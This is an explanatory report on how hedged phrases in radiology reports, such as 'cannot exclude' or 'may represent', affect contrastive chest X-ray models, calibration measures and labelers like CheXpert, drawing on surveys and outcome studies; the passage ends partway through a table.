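# How hedged and uncertain report text shapes what contrastive image-text models learn

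## Contrastive training on radiology reports, hedges and calibration

A contrastive image-text model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, that learn together from pictures and their accompanying sentences. In medicine the sentences usually come from radiology reports, which radiologists dictate after reading a scan. Hospitals already hold hundreds of thousands of these reports, so researchers can train a model to recognise diseases without paying doctors to label the training images. But the model learns from whatever the radiologists wrote, and radiologists often hedge, using words or phrases that weaken commitment to a finding, such as "possible", "may represent" or "cannot exclude".

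*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) reprints a chest X-ray report from Stanford Hospital that mixes firm and hedged statements. The radiologist firmly noted "old right rib fractures" and ruled out fluid and air in the space around the lungs with "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax". The radiologist also described a diffuse reticular pattern, a net of fine lines across the lungs, which "can be seen with an atypical infection or chronic fibrotic change". This hedge commits the radiologist to the pattern but not to its cause, which could be an infection that needs treatment now or scarring that has been there for years. The paper's labeler, a program that marks each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, marked pneumonia as uncertain. A contrastive model trains on the image and the report's sentences without these labels.

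### Two encoders and a batch

The image encoder turns an X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The text encoder turns a piece of a report into an embedding of the same length. The usual measure of how well two embeddings match is cosine similarity, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Before training, the similarity between an X-ray and its own report is meaningless. Training has to make it high and make the similarity between that X-ray and other patients' reports low.

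It does so batch by batch. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, draw N image-text pairs at random and set the model a multiple-choice question for every image: which of these N texts belongs to it? The loss for image number i, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\ell_i^{(v\to u)} = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_i, u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i, u_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

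Here v_i is the embedding of image i, u_i is the embedding of its own text, and u_k is the embedding of the k-th of the N texts in the batch. The angle brackets denote cosine similarity. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The smaller τ is, the closer the most similar text's probability gets to 1, even if its lead is slight. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the image's own text. Its negative logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

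A matching loss runs the other way and asks each text to find its image. The total is a weighted average of the two,

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,L_{\text{image}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where L_image is the first loss averaged over the N images in the batch, L_text is the second averaged over the N texts, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The formula goes by the name InfoNCE. It comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which poses the task as finding one true sample among N and shows that, at the minimum, the model's score estimates how much likelier a sample is in its context than in general.

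Suppose that in a batch of three, an X-ray has similarity 0.6 with its own report and 0.3 and 0.1 with the two others, and τ is 0.1. The exponentials are about 403, 20 and 3, so the model puts 95% on the right report and the loss is about 0.055. If the report at 0.3 is replaced with one almost identical to the right report, at 0.58, the probability of the right report drops to 55% and the loss rises to 0.60, about eleven times as much. Because the loss counts every text but the image's own as wrong, training will push the two similar reports apart, even if the other patient's report would have described this X-ray just as well.

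The contrastive loss also has no term for how firmly the radiologist stated a finding. Each X-ray has exactly one correct text, whether its report reads "pneumonia" or "cannot exclude pneumonia", and the loss rewards a correct match equally in both cases. The model can therefore learn how much doubt a hedge conveys only from the images that hedged texts tend to accompany.

The method began in radiology with ConVIRT, developed by Zhang and colleagues. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) simplified it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and called the result CLIP. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) brought the method back to chest X-rays in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*. They started from CLIP's trained weights and called their model CheXzero.

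These models differ in how much of a report the text encoder receives, which matters for hedges. ConVIRT draws one sentence at random from the report. Its chest reports average six sentences, so if only one is hedged, it is drawn about one time in six and is then the entire text. Tiu and colleagues thought the random draw could make training inconsistent and always used the impression, which is the radiologist's summary. In *CXR-CLIP*, You, Gu and colleagues (2023) use the impression and the findings section, which describes what is visible, as two texts for one study. They note that the impression includes the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the image, so hedges are probably concentrated there. None of these choices has become standard. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) still compares whole reports, impressions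 and single sentences as training texts.

### Zero-shot classification

After training, the model can classify an image by comparing it with prompts, which are sentences or phrases that each stand for a class. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on labels for the task. For ordinary photographs, Radford and colleagues write one prompt per class ("A photo of a {label}."), measure how similar each prompt is to the image, and turn the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1 using the softmax, the same fraction of exponentials as in the loss.

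Chest X-rays do not fit that scheme, because one patient can have an effusion and an enlarged heart at once, and the two should not compete for the same 100%. Tiu and colleagues therefore take each finding separately and let a positive prompt compete with its own negation, for instance "atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung) against "no atelectasis". With s⁺ for the image's similarity to the positive prompt and s⁻ for its similarity to the negative one, the probability of the finding is

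$$p = \frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)+\exp(s^{-}/\tau)}$$

if one scales the similarities by a temperature as CLIP does. Only the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ matters, and the temperature decides what it is worth. Take similarities of 0.30 and 0.28. At τ = 0.07, the value at which Radford and colleagues start their training, p is 57%. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value they allow, the same two similarities give 88%. Neither the image nor the prompts have changed.

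CheXzero does well on tests that don't measure calibration. Its mean AUC was 0.889 over five findings in 500 Stanford X-rays. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so it depends only on the order of the scores, which temperature doesn't change. To get yes-or-no answers, Tiu and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose a separate threshold for each finding, rather than using 50% for all of them.

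The wording of the prompts matters too. Tiu and colleagues warn that if the training reports describe a condition without using its usual name, the model may do poorly when prompted with that name. Hedges could cause a similar problem, because both prompts in CheXzero's pair are unhedged, while its text encoder was trained on many hedged sentences.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency: of the cases to which a calibrated model gives 30%, 30% turn out true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

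$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where Ŷ is the class that the model predicts, Y the true class and P̂ the model's confidence in its prediction. No finite test set can establish this for every value of p, so researchers sort the predictions into M groups of similar confidence and measure the gap within each. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

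$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

B_m is the m-th group, |B_m| the number of predictions in it and n the number of all predictions; acc is the share of the group that was correct and conf its average confidence. For a single medical finding it is often more natural to compare the stated probability of the finding with the share of images that really have it. Take 100 invented X-rays and a model that gives each of them one of five probabilities of pneumonia:

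| Stated probability | Images | With pneumonia | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.11. The model ranks the images sensibly, since the observed frequency rises with every row, but it is overconfident at the highest predicted probabilities, where a doctor would be most inclined to act on its predictions.

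ECE depends on how confidence is defined. Guo and colleagues measure confidence in the predicted class, so a 10% probability of pneumonia counts as 90% confidence in its absence. This definition puts the first and last lines of the example in one group and the 30% and 70% lines in another. Some of the errors then cancel, and the same predictions have an ECE of 0.07. A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. Twenty-nine of the 100 patients have pneumonia, so a model that gave all 100 a 29% probability would have an ECE of zero but would not help the doctor tell which patients have it.

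Poor calibration can be easy to correct. Guo and colleagues found that dividing a network's raw scores by one number, fitted on held-out labelled cases, was often the most effective method. This number, the temperature, has the same role as τ in the two-prompt formula.

### Doubt, ambiguity and vague words

People use "uncertainty" to mean the author's doubt, the ambiguity of the image or the vagueness of the words, and a single report can have one of these without the others.

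A radiologist's doubt while dictating a report depends on more than the image. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes radiologists routinely working with a brief summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination, and earlier images for comparison. A standard contrastive model has only the new image.

A report's hedging does not always match the ambiguity of the image. The reticular pattern in the Stanford report fits both an atypical infection and old scarring, and even a skilled radiologist could not tell which from the image alone. If the radiologist had found the same pattern on a film from three years earlier, the report might have read "chronic fibrotic change" with no hedge, although the new image would have been just as ambiguous. Conversely, a tired or inexperienced reader may hedge about an image that most colleagues would call clear.

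Report text can be vague even when the radiologist has no doubt. Irvin and colleagues give the example "heart size is stable", which doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged. Their labeler's "uncertain" mark can cover such cases along with real doubt. Hedges are also imprecise about the degree of certainty. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, point out that "probably pneumonia" conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia given patient history". They also distinguish hedging from omission. A radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" may leave out the enlarged heart that usually goes with it, and the reader cannot know whether it was absent or too obvious to mention.

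A calibrated model's uncertainty should reflect the ambiguity of the image. If the model sees only the X-ray, the probability it assigns to infection should equal the rate of infection among patients with similar X-rays. A radiologist's hedge is evidence of this rate, but it is good evidence only when the radiologist knew little beyond the image and used words that readers interpret the same way.

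### How often radiologists hedge

MIMIC-CXR is the usual training set for these models. ConVIRT's chest encoder, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP were all trained on it. Johnson and colleagues assembled it from the records of 65,379 patients seen in the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. It contains 377,110 images from 227,835 studies, where each study is one examination with its report.

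Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, searched the database's reports for 35 hedge terms and found 155,542 uses, or 0.56 per report and 1.17% of all words. "Likely", "may" and "appears" made up almost half. The total is more reliable than the rate per report, because Chen and colleagues give the number of reports as 276,778, while the database has only 227,835 studies. With one report per study, the rate would be 0.68. Their texts also average only 48 words, while Johnson and colleagues counted 145 tokens (words and similar units) per report in a sample of 2,238, so the search may have covered only sections of some reports.

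A word list is an unreliable way to find hedges. It counts "the heart appears normal" as a hedge, though few doctors would read it as doubt. It also does badly with "or", which was the most common hedge when Rabaey and colleagues had a language model pick out hedging words in context. In the Stanford report, "or" expresses doubt in "an atypical infection or chronic fibrotic change" but not in "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax".

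Rabaey and colleagues worked with Lunguage, a dataset that breaks 1,473 MIMIC-CXR reports down into 14,049 findings and marks each as definitive or tentative. The tentative ones number 2,066, about 15% of the total and 1.4 per report. This is well above the rate from the word list, partly because one hedge can cover several findings. The average also hides enormous differences between findings:

| Finding | Stated as present | Stated as absent | Hedged | Hedged share |
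|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 32 | 193 | 214 | 48.7% |
| Atelectasis | 408 | 11 | 255 | 37.8% |
| Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) | 264 | 252 | 102 | 16.5% |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 90 | 316 | 77 | 15.9% |
| Pleural effusion | 497 | 668 | 186 | 13.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 308 | 5 | 7 | 2.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 43 | 854 | 11 | 1.2% |

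Radiologists almost never hedge about a pneumothorax. They hedge more about pneumonia because, as Irvin and colleagues remark, it is a clinical diagnosis. An X-ray can suggest pneumonia, but the doctor also needs to consider symptoms such as fever and cough, and blood test results. Of 439 mentions of pneumonia in Lunguage, only 32 assert it. A model trained on reports like these learns the word almost entirely from sentences that deny pneumonia or leave it uncertain.

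## What radiologists mean by their hedges, and how often they are right

A contrastive model can treat "may represent pneumonia" as evidence about an image only if patients described that way have pneumonia at a fairly steady rate. For that, radiologists would have to mean roughly the same thing by the phrase and be right about as often as they expect to be. Researchers have surveyed doctors about the meaning of such phrases since at least 2000. Comparing the phrases with patients' eventual diagnoses is harder, and few studies have done it.

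### Numbers for phrases

Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues, in *How certain are radiologists*, sent 26 phrases to 107 radiologists at a large teaching hospital and asked how likely a diagnosis was when a report used each one. Fifty-four replied, using a scale of 1 (under 10%), 2 (about 25%), 3 (about 50%), 4 (about 75%) and 5 (over 90%). The table gives eight of the phrases, with the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lay from the mean.

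| Phrase | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| consistent with | 4.60 | 0.66 |
| likely | 3.67 | 0.52 |
| suggestive | 3.65 | 0.57 |
| may represent | 3.07 | 0.46 |
| possibly | 2.77 | 0.61 |
| unlikely | 1.84 | 0.37 |
| not excluded | 1.56 | 0.74 |
| very unlikely | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Radiologists rated "not excluded" lower than "unlikely", which a reader who took the words literally would probably not expect. It also had the widest spread of all 26 phrases. If every radiologist had rated it 1 or 2, the standard deviation could not have been much above 0.5. So although most radiologists took "pneumonia not excluded" to mean that pneumonia was improbable, a few must have put the chance at 50% or higher.

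A survey that Marina Mityul presented at a radiology conference gives a somewhat higher figure. Ridley (2016) reports in *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* that 59 radiologists and 115 patients estimated the chance of cancer implied by each of ten phrases. For "metastatic disease cannot be excluded", the median answer in both groups was 26–50%. The lowest option was 0–25%, so respondents could not specify a chance under 10%, and the radiologists' average fell between the two lowest options. Both surveys place "cannot exclude" below even odds, but neither gives a more precise estimate.

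Referring doctors, who order the scan and act on the report, may read a phrase differently from the radiologist who wrote it. In *Communication in radiology*, da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022) asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors at a cancer centre in São Paulo to place ten terms on a scale from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). The two groups' averages were close. "Suggestive", for example, got 7.80 from the radiologists and 7.59 from the referring doctors, with standard deviations of 0.96 and 1.13. Individual answers differed far more. "Compatible" averaged 9.21 among radiologists, yet at least one of them gave it a 1, and their answers for "indeterminate" covered the whole scale. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.10 to 0.35. The two groups also ordered some terms differently. Radiologists placed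 "suspicious" (8.20) well above "possible" (6.93), while referring doctors placed "possible" (7.79) slightly above "suspicious" (7.44).

Whitehead, Forbess and Lee, in *Radiology Reports*, found that most radiologists and non-radiologists agreed on 26 of 36 questions about wording. The ten on which they differed included questions about "suggestive of" and "probable". A doctor's interpretation of the same phrase can also change over time. Eleven clinicians, three of them radiologists, marked on a line the probability that each of 18 common expressions conveyed, and did so again on four occasions at least a week apart. For many of the expressions, their answers varied considerably from one sitting to the next.

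In another survey, 142 radiologists at an academic hospital chose the phrase they preferred for each of six levels of certainty. About half chose "may represent" for an intermediate likelihood, and 45% chose "consistent with" for complete confidence. Overall agreement was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.217.

These disagreements affect a contrastive model less than they affect a patient. A patient depends on one radiologist's wording and one doctor's reading of it, but a model trains on many radiologists' reports and can learn the average use of a phrase, so the disagreement acts mostly as noise. Phrases that look alike but stand for quite different probabilities, such as "cannot exclude pneumonia" and "may represent pneumonia", are a bigger problem for the model.

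### Why radiologists hedge

Radiologists often hedge because the image is ambiguous. Bruno, Petscavage-Thomas and Abujudeh write in *Communicating uncertainty in the radiology report* (2017) that radiologists face considerable diagnostic uncertainty more often than not. For *CheXthought* (2026), Sharma, Long and colleagues had 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries talk through chest X-rays from Stanford, and collected 103,592 spoken readings. The readers used hedging words in 44.2% of readings of good-quality images and 84.1% of readings of poor ones. They had no patient to treat and presumably no lawsuit to fear, so legal caution can't explain the difference. Overall, they probably hedged more than radiologists do in everyday work, because the study encouraged them to voice their doubts.

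Readers did not consistently hedge more on findings they disagreed about. They hedged most often on pneumonia (78.1% of readings) and least often on pneumothorax (47.7%), and they agreed far less about whether pneumonia was present (kappa 0.30) than about pneumothorax (0.92). This is what one would expect if ambiguous images cause both hedging and disagreement. But readers also hedged in 74.4% of readings with pleural effusion, although they agreed about it almost perfectly (0.90), and in only 49.7% of those with an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest), although they agreed poorly about it (0.36).

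Radiologists also hedge because they fear liability. The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016) discusses the phrase "not entirely excluded with absolute certainty", used of small clots in the lungs. Every doctor already knows that no scan can exclude a disease with absolute certainty, but stating it in a legal document "throws the ball back in [the ordering clinicians'] court, legally". However, McCoubrie's *The rules of actionable reporting* (2026) cites evidence that hedging does not protect radiologists from liability. Following an older article, it defines hedging as evasion to avoid commitment, as distinct from an honest statement of doubt. This report uses "hedge" more broadly to include both.

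Some hedges are just habit. In *Radiology reporting* (2018), Brady admits that almost all radiologists avoid committing themselves at times, and insert words such as "apparent" or "no obvious", consciously or not. In Radiology Business' *What happens when radiologists hedge even when certain*, the radiologist Hoang blames hedging on inexperience, fear of lawsuits and the belief that imaging is never definitive.

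Neither a reader nor a text encoder can identify the radiologist's motive from the phrase alone. If one radiologist writes "cannot exclude pneumonia" whenever a lung base is blurred, the phrase carries some information about the image. But if a colleague adds it to most normal reports, a model trained on both radiologists' reports will be shown the phrase with many clear lungs, and its embedding of the phrase will be less strongly associated with pneumonia than the first radiologist's usage warrants.

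Doctors act on a report's wording, whatever the radiologist's reasons for choosing it. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after "benign cyst".

### Checking X-ray phrases against CT scans

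In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) measured how often radiologists were right by comparing their chest X-ray reports with reports from CT, a better test that shows the chest in three dimensions. They took 2,662 pairs of reports from the 2023 records of about 70,000 patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, with the X-ray and CT in each pair no more than 12 hours apart. They treated the X-ray report as the radiologist's prediction and the CT report as the truth. They used Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to extract each finding and its certainty phrase from both reports, for example "pneumonia" with "likely".

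**From phrases to distributions.** ECE compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, but "likely" isn't a number. Wang and colleagues therefore represent each phrase as a beta distribution, a curve over all the probabilities from 0 to 1:

$$u(s)\;\propto\; s^{a-1}(1-s)^{b-1}$$

Here s is a probability, and the numbers a and b determine where the curve peaks and how wide it is. When a = b = 2, the curve is a broad hump centred on 50%, which the paper uses to illustrate "maybe". For the radiologists' phrases, the paper chooses a and b so that the curve has the same mean and variance as the answers from a survey of 142 radiologists.

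The paper's figures for "possibly" show how varied those answers were. The largest group, 17.6% of the radiologists, placed the word at 10–25%, and almost as many (16.9%) placed it at 25–75%. Another 4.9% chose 0–5%, and 0.7% chose 75–90%. These shares add up to about 40%, probably because the data come from the survey of preferred phrases described above, in which a radiologist who never chose "possibly" would not count towards any of its shares. If so, the curve shows the levels of certainty at which radiologists prefer the word. A phrase that different radiologists prefer at different levels will have a wide curve, even if each of them uses it precisely.

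**ECE for distributions.** In ordinary ECE each prediction belongs to one group of similar probabilities. In the extended version, a report counts partly towards every group, in proportion to how much of its phrase's curve lies there. The observed frequency in group m becomes

$$\hat r_m=\frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}}$$

where w_nm is the share of report n's curve that lies in group m, and y_n is 1 if the CT report confirms the finding and 0 if it doesn't. With five equal groups and the broad hump for "maybe", a single report counts as 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 of a report. The rest of the calculation works as before, except that Wang and colleagues use 100 groups.

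CT reports also contain hedges, and for a hedged CT finding, y_n becomes the share of the phrase's curve that lies above 50%. This makes the finding look more certain than the radiologist meant. For example, if the curve for "likely" has a = 6 and b = 2, its average is 75%, but about 94% of its area lies above 50%. A finding that the radiologist considered 75% probable would therefore count as 94% present.

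**Recommending other words.** A radiologist can't nudge "likely" down by four percentage points, but can write "may represent" instead. Wang and colleagues look for the best substitutions with optimal transport, a method for moving goods from where they are to where they are needed at the lowest total cost. The goods here are uses of a phrase, and the cost of moving them from phrase k to phrase l is

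$$C_{kl}=\frac{\text{ECE}(k\to l)-\text{ECE}}{a_k}$$

where ECE(k→l) is the calibration error after replacing phrase k with phrase l, and a_k is the share of uses that phrase k accounts for. A negative cost means better calibration. The result is a table of advice that might tell a radiologist to change 30% of "likely" to "maybe". The method also penalises large shifts in how often each phrase occurs. Without such a limit it could turn every "present" into "maybe", and the reports would lose most of their value.

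### Too cautious and too sure

Wang and colleagues found that radiologists were underconfident when they used low-certainty phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used high-certainty phrases such as "likely". They also tended to be underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection. Individual radiologists favored different phrases. One, whom the paper calls Bo, often wrote "may", while another, Christen, often wrote "likely". Calibration also varied among radiologists, and even two with similar calibration curves could differ in overall error.

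For edema, the paper recommends replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". For atelectasis, the main text recommends "may" instead of "absent", but a figure caption recommends "may" instead of "present". The caption is almost certainly a mistake. If radiologists are underconfident, atelectasis is present more often than their words imply, so the advice should raise the stated probability, as the main text's does. The caption's advice would lower it.

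In the main text's version, the advice for both conditions is to hedge more. McCoubrie and Hoang want radiologists to hedge less, but they are objecting to hedges that express doubt the radiologist doesn't feel. A radiologist who writes "no atelectasis" may be sincere and still be wrong, because a small area of collapse can show up on CT but not on an X-ray.

The general pattern of underconfidence at the low end and overconfidence at the high end comes partly from the method itself. Suppose radiologists write "maybe" in 100 reports, the word's curve is a broad hump centred on 50%, and CT confirms the finding in exactly 50 patients. By ordinary standards the word is perfectly calibrated. But the method spreads the 100 reports over all the probability groups, and the observed frequency is 50% in each one, including the groups for 10% and 90%. The radiologists then look underconfident in the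 low groups and overconfident in the high ones, and the ECE is 0.19 instead of zero. Using several phrases with narrower curves weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

Mistakes by the language model bias the results in the same direction. In a hand-checked sample, it extracted 97% of X-ray findings and 91% of CT findings correctly, but these figures may be too high because the researchers used the same sample to refine their set-up. Suppose 9% of the CT labels were flipped at random between present and absent. A finding with a true rate of 10% would then appear to have a rate of about 17%, and one with a true rate of 90% would appear to have a rate of about 83%. Radiologists whose estimates were exactly right would again seem to underestimate low probabilities and overestimate high ones.

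The choice of patients is another problem, because doctors don't order CT scans at random. A patient who has a CT within hours of an X-ray reported as "no atelectasis" probably has symptoms that the X-ray didn't explain. Such patients are more likely to have a lung problem than patients who went home after a clear X-ray. This could make "absent", which the paper recommends radiologists use less for atelectasis, look less reliable than it is in general use.

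The difference between conditions is better evidence than the overall pattern. The phrase curves were the same for atelectasis and infection, so the curves alone probably didn't make radiologists look too cautious about one and too sure about the other, though selection may have exaggerated the gap. If the difference is real, the rate of disease when radiologists write "likely" depends on the finding, so no single probability for the word can be right for all findings.

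### Confident readers who disagree

Without CT scans, Sharma and colleagues compared each spoken reading with the report a Stanford radiologist had originally written for the same image. In 54.3% of readings, the reader either expressed confidence and agreed with the original report or expressed uncertainty and disagreed with it. In 23.0%, the reader expressed confidence but disagreed, and in 22.7%, the reader expressed uncertainty but agreed.

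Across all images, 60.6% of readings contained hedging words. If the 54.3% consistency figure rests on the same count, confident readers agreed with the original report 42% of the time and hedging readers 37% of the time. Consistency would have been 52% even if hedging and agreement were unrelated, so a hedge was a very weak sign that a reader would differ from the original radiologist. Experience made little difference, with 53.6% consistency among second-year trainees and 54.1% among fully qualified radiologists.

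These numbers measure how often the readers agreed with the original report, not how often they were right. The original report is one radiologist's opinion, and that radiologist may have been wrong or may have known more about the patient. A reader who mentions a harmless old scar that the original report left out might also count as disagreeing. The disagreement still matters for training data, because contrastive training uses the original report as the correct text for the image, while other competent readers often interpret the image differently without hedging.

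### Hedges that meant no

*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) used a firmer standard of truth. It checked 983 CT reports on adults with suspected appendicitis at a Bangkok hospital against the final diagnosis, which came from surgery, pathology or the clinical course. Of these patients, 393 (40%) had appendicitis.

One radiologist sorted the reports by the wording of the impression. "No evidence of appendicitis" counted as negative, "likely" or "suggestive for" as positive, and "possible", "probable", "concerning" or "cannot be excluded" as indeterminate. Two other radiologists then re-read the indeterminate reports in full, without looking at the scans, and judged what the original author had meant. They could call a report negative if it implied a likelihood of appendicitis below 10%, or positive if it implied one above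 90%.

| | Reports before re-reading | With appendicitis | Reports after re-reading | With appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 479 (48.7%) | 0.8% | 512 (52.1%) | 1.0% |
| Indeterminate | 152 (15.5%) | 35.5% | 119 (12.0%) | 44.5% |
| Positive | 352 (35.8%) | 95.2% | 352 (35.8%) | 95.2% |

On average, the radiologists' wording was a good guide to whether a patient had appendicitis. The disease was rare after a negative report, common after a hedged one and almost certain after a positive one. The re-readers reclassified 33 reports, all from indeterminate to negative, and only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. In one example, the appendix was 7 mm wide, which is borderline, and the radiologist had written "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded". The re-readers took this to mean a normal appendix. Their reading fits the survey by Lakhani and colleagues, in which "not excluded"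 scored lower than "unlikely".

Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest that imprecise wording may have led to unnecessary operations, but their data don't support this very well. They cite the 61.3% of patients with indeterminate reports who had surgery, compared with 3.1% of those with negative reports. The 61.3% refers to the 119 reports that two radiologists still found indeterminate after re-reading them in full. The 33 patients whose reports were merely badly worded ended up in the negative group, where only 16 of 512 patients had surgery.

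The study also shows that the rest of a report can reveal what a hedge means. The re-readers had both the description of the appendix and the impression. A contrastive model trained only on impressions gets "cannot be excluded" without the description that would have clarified the phrase.

### Fixed scales and their critics

One remedy for disagreement among doctors about what phrases mean is to agree on a short list and define each entry. In *How sure are you, doctor?*, Panicek and Hricak describe a list they developed in 2009 and include in every radiology report so that readers can look up what a phrase means. It has five levels: "consistent with" for more than 90%, "suspicious for" or "probable" for about 75%, "possible" for about 50%, "less likely" for about 25% and "unlikely" for less than 10%. "Cannot exclude" is not on it. Such a list is meant to cut down a confusing number of phrases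 and give radiologists, referring doctors and patients the same definitions.

When da Silva and colleagues proposed a standard list, 86% of referring doctors and 68% of radiologists called it a great idea, a difference just short of the study's threshold for statistical significance. Another 28% of radiologists were not fully convinced and would use the list only where they found it plausible, and 4% thought it would hinder their daily work or add nothing to it.

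McCoubrie objects that standard lists are not widely used, and prefers that radiologists explain their doubt in free text in the conclusion, as they would to a colleague. A sentence such as "I think this is scarring, but an early infection could look the same" gives a reason for the doubt, which "possible infection" does not. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues favour three levels of certainty and doubt that five work, since earlier studies found wide variation in how people interpret the middle ones. They also tested a stricter approach, in which fixed rules derive the level from features such as the width of the appendix. The rules left 27.9% to 46.1% of cases indeterminate, far more than the radiologists' own judgement did.

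Training can change which words radiologists use. At a hospital in Karachi, Zafar and colleagues taught a certainty scale in two sessions and counted certainty phrases before and after. The count fell from 82 phrases in 40 reports to 57 in 50 reports, and the share of high-certainty phrases rose from 28% to 46%. The researchers considered this an improvement but didn't check whether the diagnoses were right. If radiologists are already too sure when they write "likely", as Wang and colleagues found, encouraging them to write it more often could worsen their calibration.

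A scale can standardise what "likely" is supposed to mean, but radiologists also need to learn how often the diagnoses they call "likely" turn out to be correct. The hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's has offered its radiologists a course on such a scale, Shinagare's *Diagnostic Certainty Scale* (2021), since August 2021. Wang and colleagues found such varied calibration in reports from 2023, after the course began. Their advice draws on outcomes, but nobody has yet tested whether radiologists would accept it or could follow it while dictating.

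## CheXpert and the choice to read "uncertain" as yes or no

An ordinary image classifier trains on a yes or no for every finding in every image, so anyone who trains one on radiology reports has to decide how to handle hedges such as "may represent atelectasis." Irvin and colleagues tried five ways when they released CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They changed only the treatment of hedges and kept the images, network and training procedure the same, so their experiment is the clearest measurement of how hedges affect a learned concept. It bears on contrastive models only indirectly, because the classifiers trained on labels and never received the sentences.

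### How the labeler handles a hedge

The CheXpert labeler processes the impression of a report in three stages. It first searches for mentions of 14 observations, using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled. The list includes indirect wording, so "infection" counted as a mention of pneumonia in the Stanford report with the reticular pattern.

The second stage classifies each mention by applying three sets of rules in order: uncertainty, negation, then uncertainty again. The first rule that matches decides the label, and a mention that matches no rule counts as positive. Irvin and colleagues added the first set so that a rule for "cannot exclude" would run before the negation rules. Otherwise, the negation pattern "exclude X" would match "cannot exclude pneumothorax" and label pneumothorax as absent, even though the radiologist was unsure.

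The third stage combines all mentions of an observation into one label for the report. Any positive mention makes the label positive. If there is no positive mention, any uncertain mention makes the label uncertain, even if another sentence denies the finding. If the report never mentions the observation, the label stays blank.

The CheXpert labeler counts a mention as positive when no rule matches it, so a gap in the rules can turn a weak hedge into a firm diagnosis. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *CheXbert* that the labeler had no rule for "cannot be entirely excluded". Most radiologists take "not excluded" to mean that a diagnosis is improbable, but the labeler would mark a diagnosis described with this version of the phrase as positive.

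On 1,000 Stanford reports, the labeler recognised uncertainty fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.936 for atelectasis, 0.924 for consolidation and 0.817 for pneumonia. F1 combines precision (the share of the labeler's uncertain marks that are right) with recall (the share of truly uncertain cases that it finds), and is 1 for a perfect labeler. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) ran the same labeler on 687 reports from Boston in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, and the scores fell to 0.400 for atelectasis, 0.214 for consolidation and 0.473 for pneumonia. About six in ten of its uncertain marks for pneumonia in the Boston reports were wrong.

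These Boston figures are based on one radiologist's reading of the reports and on few cases, with 62 uncertain mentions of pneumonia and 17 each of atelectasis and consolidation. When Smit and colleagues scored a second radiologist against the first on the same reports, the average F1 over all kinds of label was 0.805, compared with 0.743 for the labeler. So some of the labeler's apparent errors are probably disagreements about what a report means. Still, rules that fit one hospital's habits of hedging evidently don't transfer well to another's.

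### How much depends on the uncertain labels

For some findings, uncertain labels outnumber positive ones. The table gives their shares of the CheXpert training studies.

| Finding | Positive | Uncertain | Positive or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 6.78% | 12.78% | 19.56% |
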